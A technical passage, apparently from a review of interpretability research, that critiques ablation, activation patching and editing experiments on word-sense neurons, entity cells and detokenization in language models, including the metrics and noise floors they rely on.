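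GPT-2's sense accuracy before any ablation was 73%. If chance is 50%, a model that identified the sense in 46% of sentences and chose at random in the rest would be expected to get the same score. Completely removing its ability to distinguish the senses would then lower accuracy by only 23 points. In many of the remaining sentences, the clue may have come after the word, or the diagnostic tokens may have been a poor grammatical fit at that point. For example, "river" is an unlikely next word after "bank" even in sentences about rivers.

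Sense accuracy also ignores any change too small to reverse the order. If the model gives the right sense 90% of the combined probability and an ablation reduces this to 60%, the accuracy stays the same, but a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a complete failure. A graded alternative is the logit difference, which for a single pair of tokens equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

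$$z_{\text{loan}} - z_{\text{river}} = \ln \frac{p_{\text{loan}}}{p_{\text{river}}}$$

The logit difference between the two senses is 0.41 in the clean model, −0.41 after the sense swap and still 0.41 after the grammar swap. Its change can be positive or negative, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out, so it shows which sense gained. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends KL for comparing a model's full output, but treats the logit difference as the most reliable measure when measures of a specific task disagree.

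An experimenter who uses several diagnostic tokens per sense also has to decide how to combine them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on sets of words for living and non-living things. The first averaged the logits over each full set, which risked diluting the signal with words that didn't fit the context. The second averaged only the logits of the highest-scoring words, to avoid this problem. The third averaged probabilities, which compressed the results into a narrow range. The paper used the full average because it was stable across models. For "bank", with only two tokens per sense, one badly chosen token could make up half of the average.

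Changes in confidence can also affect the logit difference. In the entropy neuron example, the difference between "loan" and "river" grows from 0.41 to 1.0 only because all gaps between logits grow. An experimenter who saw only this number might conclude that the neuron suppresses the lender sense. Checking a pair unrelated to the sense, such as "the" and "of", would show the same increase and reveal that the cause is a change in confidence.

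Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often the worse of two candidates gets the better KL score. They compared circuits, sets of connections an experimenter keeps intact while overwriting the rest of the model. In four tasks with ordinary language models, they took pairs of equally large circuits and checked which better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. The worse circuit had the better KL score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

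Most of these mistakes probably mattered little, since the average difference in behaviour was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. With 100 test prompts per task, some of the reversals may also be due to chance. Changing the measure didn't help much. Across all methods, KL ranked the worse circuit as better in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probability. Geng and colleagues trace many of the errors to the overwritten activations, which put the remaining components in an unusual state regardless of the measure used.

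### Specificity and its noise floor

An ablation could damage both senses equally or mostly damage one of them. Ait Hou and Hwa measure this with specificity, which compares the changes in perplexity on sentences with the targeted sense and on sentences with the other sense:

$$\text{specificity} = \left|\Delta\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{target}} - \Delta\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{other}}\right|$$

If ablating neurons selective for the lender sense raises the perplexity of lender sentences by 2 points and leaves that of riverside sentences unchanged, the specificity is 2. It is also 2 if only the perplexity of riverside sentences rises by 2 points, or if only that of lender sentences falls by 2. The specificity is 0 if the ablation changes neither perplexity, and also if it raises both by 10 points.

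Because specificity uses an absolute value, noise alone makes it positive. Suppose an ablation affects neither sense, but the measured difference for a single word varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaged over the 53 words in Ait Hou and Hwa's GPT-2 test, the difference has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{53} \approx 0.27$. If that average is normally distributed, specificity would be about 0.8 times its standard deviation on average, or 0.22, even though the ablation does nothing. Taking the absolute value for each word before averaging would raise this to about 1.6, however many words were tested.

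Ablating a random group of neurons of the same size gives an estimate of this noise floor. In GPT-2, this lowered perplexity by 0.64 points for one sense and 0.32 for the other, a specificity of 0.32. The sense-blind group scored 0.24, which is below the floor, so it gives no sign that these neurons matter more for one sense than for the other. The floor is uncertain, though, because another random group could easily have given 0.1 or 0.5.

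Specificity can also be high because the sentences for one sense are harder to predict. If the clean perplexity is 100 for lender sentences and 50 for riverside sentences, an ablation that raises the average loss by 0.01 for both adds about 1 point to the first and 0.5 to the second. The specificity is 0.5, although the ablation affected both senses equally. Comparing changes in average loss instead of perplexity avoids this problem, and keeping the sign of the difference would show which sense the ablation harmed more.

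### Where to read the predictions and how to average them

All of these measures depend on where in the sentence the experimenter reads the predictions. Ait Hou and Hwa don't say where they measured the KL. In a left-to-right model, an ablation at "bank" can't affect any prediction made earlier in the sentence. If "bank" is the tenth of 20 tokens and the experimenter averages over all 20 positions, the first nine values are zero. A KL of 0.001 at "bank" with no effect afterwards would average out to 0.00005.

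Measuring the prediction at "bank" itself avoids this dilution, but the next token there is often something like "of" or "and". At a later position, such as after "she paid the money into the bank and asked for a", the next word is more likely to depend on the sense of "bank". But the ablation can affect that prediction only through attention heads, which can also draw on "paid" and "money" directly. A null result at the later position might mean that the ablated neurons were never needed, or that the model recovered the sense from the rest of the sentence.

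Averaging over words can hide just as much. Suppose the KL is 0.0002 for 50 words and 0.02 for three others. The mean is 0.0013, more than six times the value for a typical word, and most of it comes from the three exceptions. Large effects weigh especially heavily on mean KL because KL grows roughly with the square of the logit shift. The median would be 0.0002, which would hide the much larger effect on those three words.

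Entropy neurons could produce such exceptions in a control group. Ait Hou and Hwa's groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 average about 12 per layer, and Stolfo and colleagues analysed six entropy neurons among the 3,072 in the last layer. A random group would include at least one of the six about 2% of the time. If Ait Hou and Hwa drew a new group for each of the 53 words, this probably happened for about one of them, and that word's KL could have been unusually large for reasons unrelated to its senses.

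When the model writes its own text, the experimenter must also decide what text the clean and ablated versions read. If the ablated model writes "river" where the clean model writes "loan", each continues from a different text, and their later predictions differ partly for that reason. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, avoided this by having both versions read the tokens the clean model had written. They averaged the KL over all tokens of the response. They were testing a "synergistic core", a set of components, mostly in the middle layers, whose activity is informative mainly in combination. By this measure, ablating components in order from most to least synergistic changed the predictions more than ablating them in random order.

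When the test sentences come from a corpus such as SemCor, the intact and ablated models process the same text. This isolates the immediate effect of an ablation, but it can understate the effect on text the model generates itself. After each prediction, the ablated model receives the correct next word from the corpus, which may contain a new clue to the sense. For example, a model that had lost the financial sense of "bank" would recover it after receiving "loan". If it were generating its own text, it might have produced "river" instead and continued with the wrong sense.

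## The direct test: removing neurons that ignore a word's sense

Ait Hou and Hwa tested their causal hypothesis by mean-ablating four groups of neurons, one group at a time: those selective for one sense of a word (sense A), those selective for the other (sense B), sense-blind neurons (which register only the word) and random neurons. If sense-blind neurons drive the processing of meaning, removing them should do clearly more damage than removing random neurons.

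It did no more. Removing sense-selective neurons generally had the larger effect, which goes against the hypothesis that opens the preprint.

### The size of the change

In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons produced 3 to 5 times as much KL divergence as removing sense-blind or random ones. In the models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the logit shift, so removing selective neurons from these larger models shifted the logits only about 10% to 45% more.

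The KL values were tiny, between about 0.0001 and 0.001. For a rough comparison, Scott and colleagues kept a pair of sentences with an ambiguous word only if the model's next-token predictions in the two contexts differed by a KL of more than 0.5. In GPT-2, 167 of their 190 candidate homonym pairs passed this and their other checks. Changing the context therefore usually changed the predictions at least 500 times as much, in KL, as Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations did. Much of that difference is unrelated to the word's sense, because the contexts also differ in grammar. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue to the sense comes after the ambiguous word.

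The ablation covered all layers, so it removed a smaller share of neurons than Ait Hou and Hwa's figures suggest. They consider small effects unsurprising because they removed only about 150 neurons out of 3,000 to 20,000, but those totals are the widths of single layers. GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons in all, so a group of 142 is 0.4% of them. Pythia-12B has about 740,000, and 150 of those would be only 0.02%.

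This might explain why the ratio falls in larger models. In GPT-2, a group of 142 includes nearly all the neurons selective for one sense of a typical word. If the same proportion of neurons were selective in Pythia-12B, there would be about 2,800 per sense, and a group of 150 would include only one in 19 of them. The ratio could then fall because the experiment removed a smaller share of the relevant neurons, even if large models process senses the same way as small ones.

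Disabling a small share of neurons can still have a large effect if the experimenter has found the right ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that disabled 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the model's total, chosen for their connection to grammatical categories. This changed the grammatical category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. Ait Hou and Hwa removed about a third as large a share from GPT-2, overwrote those neurons at only one token, and measured the effect on a different scale.

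### Sense accuracy and perplexity

GPT-2's sense accuracy was 73% before ablation. It fell by 8 points without the sense-selective neurons and by less than 1 point without the sense-blind ones, a drop that Ait Hou and Hwa couldn't distinguish from random variation. Their conclusion that the selective neurons are "causally necessary" for telling the senses apart is too strong. These neurons contribute, but if chance is 50%, the model was still 15 points above it without them. Other neurons may carry weaker signals about the sense, and attention heads may bring the clue directly to later positions.

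An 8-point drop in accuracy is also surprisingly large for such a small KL. Suppose the logit difference between the two senses' diagnostic words is normally distributed across sentences, with a standard deviation of 2. The average difference would then have to shrink by about 0.45 to lower accuracy from 73% to 65%, but a KL of 0.001 corresponds to a typical shift of only 0.045. Most likely, the ablation affected the diagnostic words far more than the tokens that dominate the KL, although the mismatch could also come from where Ait Hou and Hwa took each measurement. The sense-blind result is more convincing because the effect was small on both measures.

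Ait Hou and Hwa also compared how perplexity in GPT-2 changed on sentences using each sense of 53 words. The table gives the specificity for groups of 142 neurons, with the ratios recomputed from the paper's values.

| Neurons removed | Specificity | Relative to sense-blind | Relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
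| Average of the two selective groups | 1.59 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.32 | 1.3 | 1 |

On average, the selective neurons were 5 to 6.6 times as specific as the others, but most of this difference comes from sense B. For sense A, they were only about twice as specific as random neurons. Removing the neurons selective for sense A changed the perplexity of sense-A sentences by 0.55 points, while removing random neurons changed it by 0.64.

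If "A" and "B" are arbitrary labels that differ in meaning from word to word, the two selective rows estimate the same quantity, and the 1.86 gap between them, which is larger than their average, is noise. If sense A is usually the more common sense, the gap could be real, perhaps because sentences with rarer senses have higher perplexity, which changes by more points for the same change in loss. Either way, 6.6 is not a precise measurement. Dividing by a random group's specificity adds to the uncertainty. If another random draw had given 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.32, the average selective group would have scored 16 or 3 times as high as the random group.

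A few difficult sentences could also shift the average perplexity by about half a point, since a 1% change in a sentence with a perplexity of 1,000 is 10 points. Shifts of this size may therefore be weak evidence about what the neurons do.

A smaller experiment gave more consistent results. For ten words, Ait Hou and Hwa ablated neurons only in layer 6 and found that removing selective neurons was 5 to 72 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. The 72 probably reflects a very small denominator, but the lower ratios are harder to attribute to noise. If neither ablation favoured a sense and both were equally noisy, with normally distributed differences, the ratio would exceed 5 for only about one word in eight, and would be extremely unlikely to do so for all ten. Unless Ait Hou and Hwa chose words that showed the effect, removing selective neurons is probably more specific than removing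 sense-blind ones, though how much more is uncertain.

### How much of the result the selection produces

The groups differ by definition in how well they track a word's sense, so some difference in the effect on sense choice is to be expected. The size of the expected difference is easiest to see with a single neuron. Suppose that each unit of the neuron's activation adds $c$ to the logit difference between "loan" and "river", in any context. If the neuron's average activation is $\mu_A$ in lender sentences and $\mu_B$ in riverside sentences, it separates the two contexts by $c(\mu_A - \mu_B)$. Mean-ablation gives the neuron the same activation in both, so all of this separation disappears:

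$$\text{separation lost} = |c| \times |\mu_A - \mu_B| = |c| \times \sigma \times \mathrm{SSI}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's spread within a sense and SSI is its Sense Selectivity Index, which is above 2 for a selective neuron and below 0.5 for a sense-blind one. If a selective neuron and a sense-blind neuron have the same spread and the same influence $c$, removing the selective one damages the separation more than four times as much. The difference can be even larger for whole groups of neurons, because the small differences between senses in sense-blind neurons go in both directions and partly cancel.

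A ratio of 5 or 6 is therefore about what the selection rule would produce if the model used both kinds of neuron equally. This calculation is approximate, since selective neurons may have a smaller spread than others. Unlike activations, the experiment shows that $c$ isn't zero for the selective neurons, so later parts of the model use what they add to the stream. It doesn't show that the model relies more on these neurons than on others per unit of activation.

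A perfectly sense-blind neuron could help choose a sense only by supplying a signal for "bank" that a later neuron combines with a clue about money, and the formula leaves this out. The ablation could have confirmed this version of the hypothesis if it removed the signal for "bank". If it replaced the neurons' activations with their mean over "bank" sentences alone, most of that signal would have remained, and a null result would be no evidence against this version.

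The comparison with random neurons is also narrower than it seems. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons are selective for a given word's senses, so a random group of 142 contains about one. Both groups consist almost entirely of neurons that are not sense-selective, and they differ mainly in that sense-blind neurons must also have above-median activation and an index below 0.5. The test therefore shows only that neurons that are fairly active at a word and respond similarly to its senses are no more important than average neurons.

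### The neurons that the test left out

Sense-blind neurons don't necessarily encode the word, and in the earlier illustration only 3.4% of them were form detectors. At that rate, about five of the 142 ablated neurons would have been form detectors. The actual number could be quite different, but the experiment mostly removed neurons that the hypothesis isn't about.

Ablating the form detectors would be a fairer test. An experimenter could replace the activations of the top 50 for "bank" in each layer of GPT-2 (600 neurons, 1.6% of the total) with their averages over other words. The controls should be neurons that are equally active at "bank" but respond just as strongly to other words, and removing them should shift the residual stream by the same distance. If removing the form detectors reduced sense accuracy much more than removing the controls, that would support the hypothesis. If it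 didn't, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the present result.

Nobody seems to have run this test or repeated Ait Hou and Hwa's ablation. The closest later experiment, by Scott and colleagues, zeroed or swapped the whole residual stream at a layer, so it can't show what any particular group of neurons contributes.

### Removing word identity as a set of directions

Because word identity is spread over many neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for directions in activation space that encode it. They built this lexical identity subspace from synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database. "Sofa" and "couch" share a meaning, so the directions in which their activations differ should mostly reflect which word is present. Projecting out the leading directions removes part of the word's identity from all neurons at once.

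The table shows how this changed the overlap between activations, averaged over layers. The gap is $M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{sense}}$, the numerator of the lexical contribution ratio $R_{\text{lex}}$.

| Directions removed | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 ratio | Pythia-1B gap | Pythia-1B ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.65 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
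| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 | −0.032 | below 0 |

Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the dimensions in either model, reduces the ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B, and the gap by 60% and 66%, respectively. The preprint's text and table are inconsistent about which quantity the 37–51% refers to, but the table's values fit the ratio. With 50 directions removed, the gap is negative, so synonyms have more similar activations than two senses of one word. Ait Hou and Hwa take this to mean that the effect of word identity is gone, though a negative gap suggests that the projection overcorrects.

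The preprint is inconsistent about how the gap closes. According to the same table, removing 20 directions from GPT-2 raises the similarity for pairs that share only a word by 0.019 and lowers it for synonyms by 0.054. Those changes would widen the gap by 0.073, to 0.192, but the table reports that it shrinks by 0.072. The figures for Pythia-1B have the same problem. If the signs of the two changes are reversed, the figures are consistent, and the projection makes two uses of one word less alike and synonyms more alike, as one would expect. But Ait Hou and Hwa explain in the text why synonyms should become less alike, so the problem isn't just a misprint in the table.

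The baseline ratio for GPT-2 is also odd, because it is 0.65 here but the twelve ratios that Ait Hou and Hwa report for the model's individual layers average 0.48. They may have used different words for the two analyses or averaged differently.

Even if the gap closes, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the directions come from differences between synonyms. Removing them should make those synonyms more alike almost automatically. If Ait Hou and Hwa measured the gap on the same synonyms, part of the reduction was guaranteed. They could avoid this by finding the directions with one set of words and measuring the gap on another.

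The directions also depend on the method used to find them. In a version without dictionary labels, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced each synonym with the word whose token vector was closest, giving 393 pairs. The new subspace's overlap with the original was 0.19 to 0.25, which is well above the 0.026 for a random subspace but only partial.

These results all concern the similarity of activations. Ait Hou and Hwa did not measure how removing the subspace affects sense accuracy or the KL of the model's predictions, although this would be the most direct test of whether the model uses the word signal. It would also address the main weakness of the ablations, which removed a few neurons and left the same information in thousands of others. The test would project out the 20 directions from the MLP activations at "bank" in every layer and check whether the model still preferred "loan" in lender sentences.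 The control would remove 20 other directions that carry as much of the variation in activations. Randomly chosen directions would be too weak, since 20 of them would typically contain only about 0.65% of the variation in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

A drop in sense accuracy would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, especially if other words' predictions hardly changed. If accuracy stayed the same, the word's identity might still reach later layers by another route, since the token's original vector is still in the stream and attention heads also add to the signal. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the activations of attention heads, like those of MLP neurons, are more similar for two senses of one word than for synonyms, in every layer of every model.

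### Better classifiers and better edits

Ait Hou and Hwa also report two practical benefits of separating sense-selective from sense-blind neurons. First, keeping only the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons raised a classifier's accuracy on Wikipedia sentences from 88.3% to 89.8%.

This helps someone who wants a classifier, but it isn't evidence of what GPT-2 itself uses. A classifier with thousands of inputs and few training sentences tends to pick up chance patterns, so removing the less informative inputs often improves it. GPT-2's later layers read whatever the neurons' fixed vectors add to the stream, with no new classifier trained for each noun. The classifier would benefit from a selective neuron's activation even if those layers completely ignored the neuron's vector. For the same reason, the 83.6% accuracy of classifiers that used only sense-blind neurons doesn't show that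 the model uses the sense information in those neurons.

The second benefit is in editing what a model has learned. Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022 for changing a single fact by altering the weights of one MLP layer. They scored how well each edit stayed confined to the intended sense. Edits restricted to sense-selective neurons scored 0.540, compared with 0.519 and 0.512 in the two comparison conditions. The improvement is probably not due to chance (they report $p = 0.002$), but it is only about 4% to 5%.

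An edit restricted in this way would leak less even if the model had never used the selective neurons. ROME changes the vectors $v_i$ that neurons add to the stream. If it adds $c_i u$ to the vector of neuron $i$, where $u$ is the direction of the edit, then on text $x$ the stream changes by

$$\Delta h(x) = \sum_i c_i\, a_i(x)\, u$$

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 1.4 in lender sentences and 1.0 in riverside sentences. To move the stream by 1 in lender sentences, the edit needs $c_i = 1/1.4 \approx 0.71$, which moves the stream by 0.71 in riverside sentences. If the neuron instead averages 1.2 in both, an edit that moves the stream by 1 in lender sentences also moves it by 1 in riverside sentences. This calculation doesn't use the neuron's original vector, so the results would be the same even if that vector were zero and ablating the neuron before the edit had no effect.

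Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading. They tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B answer questions more truthfully by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They used a standard edit, which shifts each head's output along the direction separating the two kinds of answer. Editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

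The difference largely disappeared once Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The best edits to random heads were often as good as the best edits to the chosen heads, and about as good as training the whole model to be truthful. They then tried editing single heads, picking 24 at random. Editing any one of five of these heads worked as well as training the whole model, yet none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They argue that the original difference arose because the choice of heads and the standard edit used the same activation statistics, so the edit suited the chosen heads better. The Sense Selectivity Index could similarly favour neurons that make it easy to confine an edit to one sense, whether or not the model uses them to tell the senses apart.

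An earlier study of factual edits suggests the same thing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compares how well edits work with the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers use to locate where a model recalls a fact. Previous work had compared the two only after averaging over many facts. For individual facts, the tracing results were unrelated to how well the edits worked.

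## Necessity and sufficiency: neurons for whole words and named entities

A component is necessary for an ability if removing it abolishes the ability, and sufficient if activating it produces the ability in a given setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ablation as the test for necessity, and activation patching into a text that lacks the relevant information as the test for sufficiency.

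*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer makes "Prize" more likely when both words are present there. The head is necessary because the model can't complete the phrase without it. But it isn't sufficient. If an experimenter inserts its output into a text about a wooden table, the neuron stays inactive because "Peace" is missing. Redundancy can make a component sufficient but not necessary, as when either of two neurons could produce "Prize" alone.

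A group of neurons can also be necessary when no single member is. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Zeroing any one of them did almost no damage. Zeroing all six changed the predictions by a median KL of 4.99 on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", about 5,000 times the largest values in Ait Hou and Hwa's ablations. The reverse test kept these six, plus four neurons that matter for many kinds of text, and zeroed the other 86,000-plus neurons in those layers, which gave a median KL of 0.053. The six are therefore nearly sufficient for what those layers' MLPs contribute, although the attention heads and the other layers were left running.

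The larger group that these six neurons belong to is closely tied to the word "an". It passed both tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". A few neurons tied to a word can matter a great deal, but here they matter for its form. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential" and the ablated model's was "crucial", which means nearly the same thing but breaks the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound.

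The difference between a model relying on a component and relying on the information it carries also applies to directions in activation space. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that deleting the one direction a probe found leaves the information in the remaining directions, so the model may still be using that information.

### One neuron for Barack Obama

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that are necessary and sufficient for recalling facts about a person, place or other named thing. They call these entity cells. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that stands for one person. The name goes back to a story by the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin about a surgeon who destroys several thousand neurons to make a patient forget his mother, then looks for the cells for "grandmother". Scientific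 American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* retells the story.

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions, and put each name into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They then converted each activation to a $z$-score, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, measured in standard deviations. The neuron with the highest stability score became the candidate cell:

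$$S_j = \frac{\left(\text{mean of } z_j\right)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_j}$$

The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A neuron with $z$-scores of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. The score is high when activation is strong and steady, much like Ait Hou and Hwa's score for form detectors, but it doesn't compare the name with other names.

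In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5 out of 28. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the model identifies entities early. But the score probably favours early layers, because it penalises neurons whose activation changes with the surrounding phrase, and early layers have incorporated the least information from that phrase.

The score is also noisy because, according to the paper's limitations section, it uses only two prompts per entity. A neuron with $z$-scores of 2.000 and 2.002 would score about 4,000, far above the neuron in the example, even though it responds much less to the name. The model has more than 500,000 neurons, so some near-ties like this are likely. The interventions are therefore needed to test whether a candidate matters for the entity.

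### What suppressing the cell shows

To test necessity, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a factor, which they lowered from 1 to −3. They scored the model's recall of facts about the entity, using its answers about unfamiliar names as a baseline. With the Obama cell's factor at −3, the score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 cells passed automated checks. These required, among other things, that the intervention substantially reduce recall for the matching entity without breaking the model generally.

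Negative scaling reverses a neuron's output instead of removing it. Scaling the Obama cell by −3 therefore pushes the residual stream away from Obama, and moves it four times as far as zero-ablation would. A model that could recall the facts without the neuron might still fail under that push, so the score at a factor of 0 would be a much better test of necessity than the score at −3.

The Trump control is also easier to pass than it looks. If the Obama cell is nearly inactive at "Trump", multiplying its activation by −3 changes almost nothing there. The control shows that the cell is selective for Obama, but not that multiplying other neurons active at "Obama" by −3 would do less damage. An experimenter could test that by scaling those neurons until they changed the residual stream as much as reversing the Obama cell does.

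### What activating the cell shows

For the sufficiency test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the model's internal vector at X to an average over many entities, which tells the later layers that X is some entity but not which one. They then set the candidate cell's activation to

$$a' = m + \alpha(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the cell's value in the average vector and $v$ is its value when the real name is present. With $\alpha = 1$, the cell has its normal activation for that entity. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

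With the real names in place, the model correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities by this standard. On those 109, activating the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3% of the answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron. When the method worked, one neuron was nearly always enough. Under a stricter criterion for whole entities, 74 of the 131 passed with one neuron and 75 with up to five.

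The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic because Yona and colleagues tried nine values of $\alpha$, from 1 to 200, and kept the best one for each entity. They didn't tune the suppression test this way. Choosing the best value can't explain the whole difference, because if a wrong cell succeeded 1.8% of the time at each value, choosing the best of nine could raise its success rate to about 16% at most. But a cell activated 200 times as strongly as usual may have effects it never has in normal use.

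Alternatively, the cell may make words associated with Obama, including "Michelle", more likely whatever the question asks. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only the first token cannot exclude such priming. Asking several questions about the same person and checking whether the top answer changes with the question would help rule it out.

Even without these problems, the injection result wouldn't show that the cell is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that changing a component can change the model's behaviour even if other components could have done the same. The Obama cell may be one of several components that can each lead the model to retrieve the facts.

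Results in other model families were much weaker:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities that then passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The injection column allows up to five neurons per entity. In OLMo, suppressing the neuron also harmed recall about the control entity. The other two of the seven models were relatives of Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron as Qwen2.5-7B for 190 of the 200 entities, which is unsurprising because it started from the same weights. Qwen3-8B gave mixed results, and its Obama test was noisy enough that Yona and colleagues switched to London and Paris.

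### A person or a name?

Yona and colleagues used aliases and other variants to test whether the cells respond to an entity or only to one of its names. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top cell. Versions of "Paris" in several scripts also shared a top cell, as did "FBI" and its full name, which have no word in common. Yona and colleagues conclude that the cells give access to the entity's identity rather than to one sequence of tokens. In the four models from other families, variants led to exactly the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time.

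The paper's list of cells suggests a limit to this conclusion. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" have the same top cell, as do "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". Both names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the name. Both Madrid entries passed the suppression test, so one neuron counts as the cell for a city and for a football club. That neuron seems to respond to the word "Madrid" more than to which of the two the writer means.

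Film titles raise the same question. The neurons for "Seven", "Up" and "Cars" all passed the suppression test, but in a phrase like "The origin of Seven", only the capital letter suggests a film. The neuron for "Seven" could equally be a neuron for the number. If so, suppressing a word's neuron impaired recall of facts about one of the things the word names. That result would fit Ait Hou and Hwa's hypothesis better than their own null result for sense-blind neurons does. Comparing the neuron's activation in "seven apples" and "the film Seven" would show which it is.

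A model can also identify entities without a neuron for each. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues measured whether the internal representations of five models group mentions of the same entity and separate mentions of different ones. They report that the models do this effectively. Such grouping could come from many neurons that each respond to several entities.

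### How a model assembles a word from pieces

Feucht and colleagues' probes had suggested that early layers combine the tokens of a word or name, a process called detokenization. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used ablation to test the MLPs' role in this process.

They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B and split ordinary single-token words in two, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". At each layer, they compared the residual stream at the last piece with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. If the vector for "eating" was the closest match, they counted the word as retrieved. For words that normally take several tokens, they inserted the vector from the last piece into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 77.4% of these words, the vector from at least one layer was enough for the model to write out the whole word.

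Kaplan and colleagues found the layers, about 5% of the total, whose MLP output at a word's last piece matched the whole word. Setting that output to zero cut retrieval from 85% to 18%. Doing the same in an equal number of random layers had little or no effect.

Part of this drop follows from using the same comparison to choose the layers and to score the result. Ignoring normalisation, the match between the stream $h$ and the vector $e_w$ for word $w$ is a sum of contributions:

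$$e_w \cdot h = e_w \cdot h_0 + \sum_\ell e_w \cdot a_\ell + \sum_\ell e_w \cdot m_\ell$$

Here $h_0$ is the last piece's token vector, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention heads and the MLP add in layer $\ell$. Removing the $m_\ell$ that best match the word lowers the sum directly, even if no later component used them. The result shows that the MLPs supply much of the whole-word signal, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that signal.

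Kaplan and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model could complete "The capital of [country] is" when they split the country's name in two. Accuracy was 88% before the ablation, 74% after random ablations and 41% after removing the MLP outputs that matched the country's name. This is better evidence that the model uses the signal, because the test doesn't depend on the comparison that selected the layers. But it can't isolate the effect of the word, because each ablation removed everything a layer's MLP added at that position, which may have included facts about the country as well as its name. Random ablations don't fully control for this, since the model may retrieve such facts in other layers.

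### Inside the word factory

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and the MLP more precisely. They also split single-token words in two, and they measured success by "canonicity", the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece and the stream for the same word as one token, at layer 30 of Llama-2-7B's 32. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When "advanced" is split as "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts tokens like "technology", but when it is split as "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

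Busigin and Pinter built over 12,000 pairs, each with one successful split and one failed split. In about half, the last piece was the same, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the residual stream moved towards the successful word. Copying the attention output in the second layer (layer 1) closed 53% of the gap, so the model began to treat "err" + "or" as "poor". The same patch closed only about 6% of the gap for ordinary two-word phrases like "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

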